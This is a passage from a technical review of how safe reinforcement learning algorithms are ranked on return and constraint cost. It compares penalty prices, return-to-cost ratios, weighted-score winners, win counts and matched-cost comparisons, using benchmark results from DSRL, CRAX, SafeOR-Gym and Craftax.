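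TraC has almost the same suite average as RCDT but the opposite weakness, averaging 0.74 on navigation and 1.38 on velocity. If the two families counted equally, RCDT would average 0.74, CDT 0.82 and TraC 1.06. CDT would then pass and TraC would fail, the reverse of their published results.

FISOR's average cost varies more between suites than any other method's, from 0.03 to 3.81. The 3.81 comes mainly from the four Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a robot drives in circles, where FISOR's costs range from 10.52 to 18.02 and make up 87% of its total on the suite. On the other 13 tasks, FISOR averages 0.65 and RCDT 0.76. FISOR is within the limit on 11 of the 17 tasks and very far outside it on a few, but an average of 3.81 makes it look unsafe on all of them. That could mislead someone choosing a method for a job unlike driving in circles.

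Counting the tasks on which a method exceeds the limit keeps one task from offsetting or dominating the others, but it doesn't measure how large the violations are. BC-Safe and FISOR both exceed the limit on six tasks, but FISOR's average violation is 1.69, about ten times BC-Safe's 0.17. The two measures also give different answers about which method is safest. TraC exceeds the limit on the fewest tasks, while RCDT has the lowest average violation. An evaluator should report both figures.

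The choice of tasks also affects these averages. The comparison leaves out DSRL's four Button tasks. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) includes them, and CDT exceeds the limit on all four, with costs between 1.57 and 1.68. CDT's average cost over that paper's 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks is 1.06, which is above the limit. Without the Button tasks, the average falls to 0.93, which is below it.

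CDT's average on the same 17 tasks is thus 0.93 in one paper and 1.09 in the other, which retrained it. In both papers it violates the limit on eight of the tasks, though only six of those eight are the same. Su and colleagues report such a count for their own method, B2R, which meets the limit on 35 of DSRL's 38 tasks. A count for CDT would have shown readers of either paper that it failed on nearly half of the 17 tasks, whether its average was above or below 1.

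## Comparisons that price safety against return or report them separately

Evaluators who don't want to give safety absolute priority can combine return and a penalty for unsafe behaviour into one score, so that enough return makes up for the penalty. They can also report return and safety separately and let readers weigh them, or tune the algorithms to match on one measure and compare them on the other.

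### A price for each unit of violation

The simplest price deducts a fixed number of points, λ, for each unit of violation:

> score(π) = R(π) − λ × v(π)

For the four policies on the Goal-like task, the scores are 0 for Idle, 15 for Careful, 25 − 2λ for Fast and 20 − 35λ for Reckless. Their order depends on λ:

| λ | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| below 0.14 | Fast, Reckless, Careful, Idle |
| 0.14 to 0.57 | Fast, Careful, Reckless, Idle |
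| 0.57 to 5 | Fast, Careful, Idle, Reckless |
| 5 to 12.5 | Careful, Fast, Idle, Reckless |
| above 12.5 | Careful, Idle, Fast, Reckless |

Fast ranks above Careful when λ is below 5, because its ten extra points of return outweigh its two extra units of violation. When λ exceeds 12.5, Fast also ranks below Idle, and the order matches that of the safety-first rule.

The same thing happens with any fixed set of policies. A safe policy s ranks above an unsafe policy u when:

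> λ > (R(u) − R(s)) / v(u)

Each pair of a safe and an unsafe policy has its own threshold, and a λ above the highest threshold ranks every safe policy above every unsafe one. No single λ is high enough for every policy that might be added later. For example, a policy with a return of 25 and a cost of 25.01 would rank above Idle until λ exceeded 2,500.

A finite λ also removes the jump at the limit. With λ = 4, raising Fast's cost from 25 to 25.01 lowers its score by only 0.04. This suits someone who has an actual price for violations, such as a company that pays a fixed repair bill for every unit over the limit. However, the score doesn't show whether a policy is safe. With λ = 4, Fast scores 17 and Careful 15, and a reader who sees only these scores can't tell that Fast broke the limit.

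The same λ can also be strict on one task and lenient on another, because returns have different scales. With λ = 1, FOCOPS comes first on CRAX's easiest Goal task, where it exceeds the cost limit by 0.1. On the easiest task in which a humanoid must obey a speed limit, λ = 1 puts plain PPO first, with a return of 5,376 and a cost of 1,153, about 46 times the cost limit. For a safe algorithm to come first, λ would have to exceed about 29 on the Goal task and about 95 on the humanoid task.

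Training methods that weight cost against reward have the same difficulty. RCPO, introduced in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), subtracts λ times the cost from the reward at every step and adjusts λ during training to meet the constraint. PPOCost, a baseline that Tomilin and colleagues tested, fixes the weight at 1 on every task. On the easiest level, its cost was 1.0 on the humanoid task, 10.2 on Goal and 150.8 on Push. *Recovery RL* (2020) also found that the results of its comparison methods were relatively sensitive to λ.

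The shape of the penalty also affects whether training produces a policy that meets the cost limit. If each unit of cost above the limit brings five more points of return, a linear penalty with λ = 6 makes every violation a net loss. A quadratic penalty of 6v², where v is the cost above the limit, is smaller than the added return when v is small. The net gain, 5v − 6v², is highest at v ≈ 0.42, so the learner does best by exceeding the limit slightly. Raising the coefficient from 6 to 60 reduces the best violation to about 0.042, but no finite coefficient reduces it to zero. *CSPO* (2026) states more generally that smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity, while certain penalties with a kink can do so with a finite coefficient. It adds that large coefficients can make policies overly conservative.

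### Return divided by cost

Ranking algorithms by the ratio of return to cost seems to avoid having to choose λ. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) uses this ratio only when neither of two algorithms dominates the other, and then ranks the one with the higher ratio first. Otherwise, the dominant algorithm ranks first.

Their method, TU-Recovery, trains a robot alongside a recovery policy that takes over in risky situations. Two variants, SL and GC, also reward the robot for acting as the recovery policy would. These are the results of ten runs with the recovery policy switched off:

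| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 22.1 | 15.8 | 1.40 |
| TU-Recovery | 23.7 | 8.0 | 2.96 |
| TU-Recovery with GC | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.90 |
| TU-Recovery with SL | 22.2 | 4.3 | 5.14 |

The highest return is 7% above the lowest, but the highest cost is 3.7 times the lowest, so ranking by ratio gives the same order as ranking by cost. With a limit of 25, all four would be safe, and the safety-first rule would rank plain TU-Recovery first.

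Wang and colleagues also computed two ratios over all of training. SL ranks last of the three recovery methods on maximum return divided by maximum cost, but narrowly first on average return divided by average cost.

The ratio of return to cost is almost meaningless when costs are near zero. On the middle level of CRAX's humanoid speed-limit task, PPOCost has a return of 1,542 and a cost of 0.4, and PPO-Lagrangian has a return of 1,594 and a cost of 13.9. Both are safe and their returns differ by 3%, but their ratios are about 3,900 and 115. Because the cost of 0.4 is rounded, the first ratio could be between about 3,400 and 4,400.

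*Recovery RL* plots the ratio of successes to violations during training, and its curves are sawtooth-shaped because every violation causes a sudden drop. In a plain ratio, the second violation halves the score, while the 101st lowers it by only about 1%. Dividing return by cost can also rank the more harmful policy higher when returns are negative. A return of −5 gives a ratio of −0.5 with a cost of 10 and −0.1 with a cost of 50.

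A ratio of return to cost is a sensible way to compare algorithms in one situation, when an operator may cause a fixed total cost and can run as many episodes as that allows. With a total of 2,700 units, Fast could run 100 episodes and collect 2,500 points, while Careful could run 112 and collect 1,680. Most safety limits apply to each episode or to the average episode, so this situation is rare.

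### A winner over a range of weights

Instead of choosing one price, an evaluator can try many. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, do this for a benchmark of planning problems, such as stocking warehouses, scheduling maintenance and running power plants. They compare eight algorithms on each problem in three steps:

1. Keep the algorithms that no other algorithm dominates on return and cost.
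2. Score each of these for 101 evenly spaced values of α, from 0 to 1.
3. Name the algorithm that has the highest score for the most values of α.

The score is:

> S(α) = α × normalized return − (1 − α) × normalized cost

Both measures run from 0 to 1 within each problem. At α = 0 only cost counts, and at α = 1 only return counts. The next table lists the published winners for the eight main problems. The last column applies the safety-first rule to the same results, with a limit of 25 and return breaking ties between equal costs. SACPID is a version of SAC-Lagrangian that adjusts its penalty with a feedback controller.

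| Problem | Undominated algorithms | Winner over the range of α | Winner under the safety-first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 1 | CRPO | CRPO |
| Maintenance | 4 | SAC-Lagrangian and SACPID | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Maintenance with random failures | 5 | TRPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Switching power plants on and off | 2 | FOCOPS | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Grid storage | 2 | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
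| Blending | 5 | FOCOPS | FOCOPS |
| Factory scheduling, first version | 1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Factory scheduling, second version | 2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |

The two methods disagree on only two problems. On the power plant problem, FOCOPS has no cost, while TRPO-Lagrangian has a cost of 9.19 and a return about 1% better. Both are safe, so their difference in cost doesn't affect the safety-first ranking. Preferring FOCOPS is reasonable here if every broken operating rule matters.

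The disagreement about maintenance is much harder to defend. An agent runs three compressors that supply gas to customers, and its return is minus what it spends on electricity and on gas from outside. If 0 and 1 stand for the lowest and highest results of the eight algorithms, the 101 values of α divide as follows:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Values of α for which it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
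| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1,273 | 20 | 36 |
| FOCOPS | −1,143 | 616 | 25 |
| SAC-Lagrangian and SACPID (identical results) | −274 | 11,461 | 40 |

The winners' costs are more than 450 times the limit of 25, and TRPO-Lagrangian is the only safe algorithm of the eight. Part of the winners' high return probably comes from failing to do the task, since Ramanujam and colleagues report that SAC-Lagrangian had the highest rates of unmet demand and maintenance failures. They warn that normalization can shrink large differences in violation and so occasionally favour methods with high returns. This happens here, because on a scale where the worst cost is 11,676, FOCOPS's cost of 616 becomes about 0.05, which looks almost as good as TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.

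The result also depends on which algorithms are compared. Without FOCOPS, TRPO-Lagrangian would win, leading for 52 values of α against 42 for the two SAC methods. FOCOPS leads mostly at the cautious end of the range, where TRPO-Lagrangian would otherwise lead.

Ramanujam and colleagues adopted this procedure because a single score can obscure trade-offs. But naming one winner reintroduces a hidden weighting, because it treats all 101 values of α as equally important. Someone who runs a gas supply would probably care only about the values near 0, so the plots of S(α) that accompany the results are more useful to them than the winner's name.

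Weighted scores can also fail to rank a good compromise first at any weight. Among the four invented policies, Careful is undominated on return and cost, but no value of α puts it first, because a mixture of two other policies would do better. Running Fast in eight episodes out of nine and Idle in the ninth gives the same average cost as Careful, 24, and an average return of 22.2 against Careful's 15. Any weighted sum of averages that ranks Careful above Idle therefore ranks Fast above Careful. This matters if an operator can't mix policies, or if the limit applies to every episode and Fast would exceed it each time.

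Unlike most robot benchmarks, SafeOR-Gym consists mostly of fully predictable problems, so an optimization program can compute the best possible return that obeys every constraint. On the inventory problem, that optimum is 11,266. CRPO came first among the learning algorithms with 7,599, but a classical rule that orders a fixed amount whenever stock falls to a set level earned 10,949. A comparison with the optimum doesn't depend on which algorithms are included, and it shows when even the top-ranked algorithm performs poorly.

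### Counting wins and safe tasks

Tomilin and colleagues report return and safety separately for CRAX, which has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, or 24 in total. An algorithm wins a task if it has the highest return among the algorithms with a cost below 25. Its safe share is the percentage of tasks on which its cost is below 25.

| Algorithm | Wins, level 1 | Wins, level 2 | Wins, level 3 | All wins | Safe share |
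|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| PPOPID | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 79% |
| PPOCost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

P3O has the most wins, and PPO-Lagrangian stays within the safety limit on the largest share of tasks. FOCOPS is second on both measures, ahead of the other five algorithms. Reporting the measures separately is helpful because it shows that P3O breaks the limit on more than a quarter of the tasks despite having the most wins.

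Counting only wins is misleading because it ignores second places. PPO and PPO-Lagrangian each win two tasks, but under the safety-first rule PPO-Lagrangian does better than PPO on 22 of the 24. PPO's wins come from tasks where the cost limit is so loose that an algorithm can stay within it while ignoring cost.

An algorithm can also win with a return close to zero. On the hardest version of a task in which a six-legged robot must walk with most of its feet off the ground, P3O wins with a return of 0.1, while the four other safe algorithms have 0.0 and PPO, which is unsafe, has 15.6. That win counts as much as P3O's win on the hardest Goal task, where its return is 56.0 and the next safe algorithm's is 7.0.

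The choice of rivals affects these counts too. CRPO has three wins and PPO-Lagrangian two. If P3O had not taken part, three of its wins would have gone to PPO-Lagrangian and one to CRPO, which would put PPO-Lagrangian ahead by five to four. (This leaves out the walking task, where four algorithms would tie at 0.0.)

The share of tasks on which an algorithm is safe doesn't depend on the other algorithms in the comparison, which is an advantage. But this measure treats a cost of 25.1 the same as a cost of 461, and it gives full credit to an algorithm that does nothing. For example, FOCOPS is safe on all three versions of the walking task, with returns of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.0. Also reporting the share of tasks on which an algorithm is both safe and above a minimum return would show how much of its safety comes from inactivity.

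### Comparing at equal cost or equal return

A matched comparison separates how good an algorithm is from how cautiously its developers tuned it. The evaluator adjusts each algorithm's penalty, training limit or safety margin until all the algorithms have the same cost, then compares their returns. The evaluator can also match returns and compare costs.

Suppose the developers of Fast retrain it with a stricter limit, and its cost falls to 24 and its return to 19. Its return is now four points higher than Careful's at the same cost, although the original version ranked below Idle under the safety-first rule. Comparing algorithms at equal cost answers the practical question of which one has the higher return at a given level of safety.

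Equal costs are not enough if the algorithms have had unequal tuning in other respects. Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings of four algorithms on CRAX's easiest Push task. One of these settings, the clip, controls how far PPO-based methods can change the policy in one update and has nothing to do with safety. FOCOPS doesn't use it. The table gives return and cost for the default clip of 0.3 and for 0.1, averaged over three seeds:

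| Algorithm | Clip of 0.3 | Clip of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 / 24.6 | 81.2 / 24.9 |
| PPOPID | 31.4 / 25.2 | 81.4 / 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 / 25.3 | 82.1 / 25.9 |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 / 24.2 | not applicable |

All the costs are within 1.7 of each other, so this is close to a matched comparison. FOCOPS looks clearly best with the default clip but comes last by a wide margin with the smaller one, and even its best setting in a separate set of longer runs reached only 71.2. Its win on this task in the main results is therefore weak evidence about its way of handling safety.

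A match on average cost can also hide differences between episodes. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, examined this in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers food and materials. In one of their tests, killing a harmless animal is an easy way to get food but counts as one unit of cost. They trained agents in four ways:

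- a fixed penalty for each kill, in some versions with an early end to the episode
- a weighted sum of return and penalty, with five different weights
- a Lagrangian penalty, with a limit on the average number of kills
- a budget for each episode, where return counts only while the agent stays within the budget

The fourth method applies a softened lexicographic rule within each episode. If an agent is allowed one kill and kills twice, it loses nearly all credit for that episode's return, and good behaviour in other episodes can't make up for it.

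An unrestricted agent had a return of 37.1 and killed an animal in 95% of episodes. All four methods could bring kills close to zero, with returns between about 31 and 32. On a plot of average return against average kills, their results lie along the same curve, so these two averages could not be used to rank one method above another.

Singh and colleagues explain why this had to happen. Both averages depend only on how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and not on how those actions are divided among episodes. A method that controls each episode therefore can't beat a well-tuned weighted sum on such a plot. They then compared agents with similar returns and looked at single episodes:

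| Method | Return | Episodes with more than one kill | Tail cost (worst 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one kill per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The first two agents are well matched, and the budget reduces both the frequency of extra kills and the tail cost, though the Lagrangian agent does nearly as well. The third agent is a poorer match. Singh and colleagues say the comparison favors the weighted sum because this agent has a higher return, but a higher return on this curve comes with more kills. Its kill rate per time step was nearly twice that of the others, so its heavier tail is partly due to its place on the curve rather than its training method.

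The agents with a budget also observed their running totals of return and penalties, which could have explained their advantage. Singh and colleagues gave the weighted-sum method the same information, and its tail cost stayed about the same at a similar return (1.12 against 1.18). This suggests that the advantage came from the training objective.

A second test limited the agent to harvesting eight units of wood per episode and produced a larger gap. At a return of about 34.5, the tail cost was 1.14 with the budget and 3.73 with the Lagrangian penalty. This evidence is weaker because one training run collapsed and the agents used little of their budget. Both tests also used the same game, with only three seeds per setting.

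Singh and colleagues accept averages for some kinds of limit. If the limit is on electricity or bandwidth, a saving in one episode makes up for excess use in another, so the average is the right thing to match. It is the wrong thing to match when the limit is on harm to a living creature, so an evaluator should instead match the average return and then report the whole distribution of costs.

Matched comparisons need far more training than the other methods, because each algorithm must run at several settings. Singh and colleagues trained 183 agents for about three hours each. The result also applies only near the matched level. At the strict end of their curve, hardly any agent killed anything, so there was almost no tail on which to compare the algorithms.
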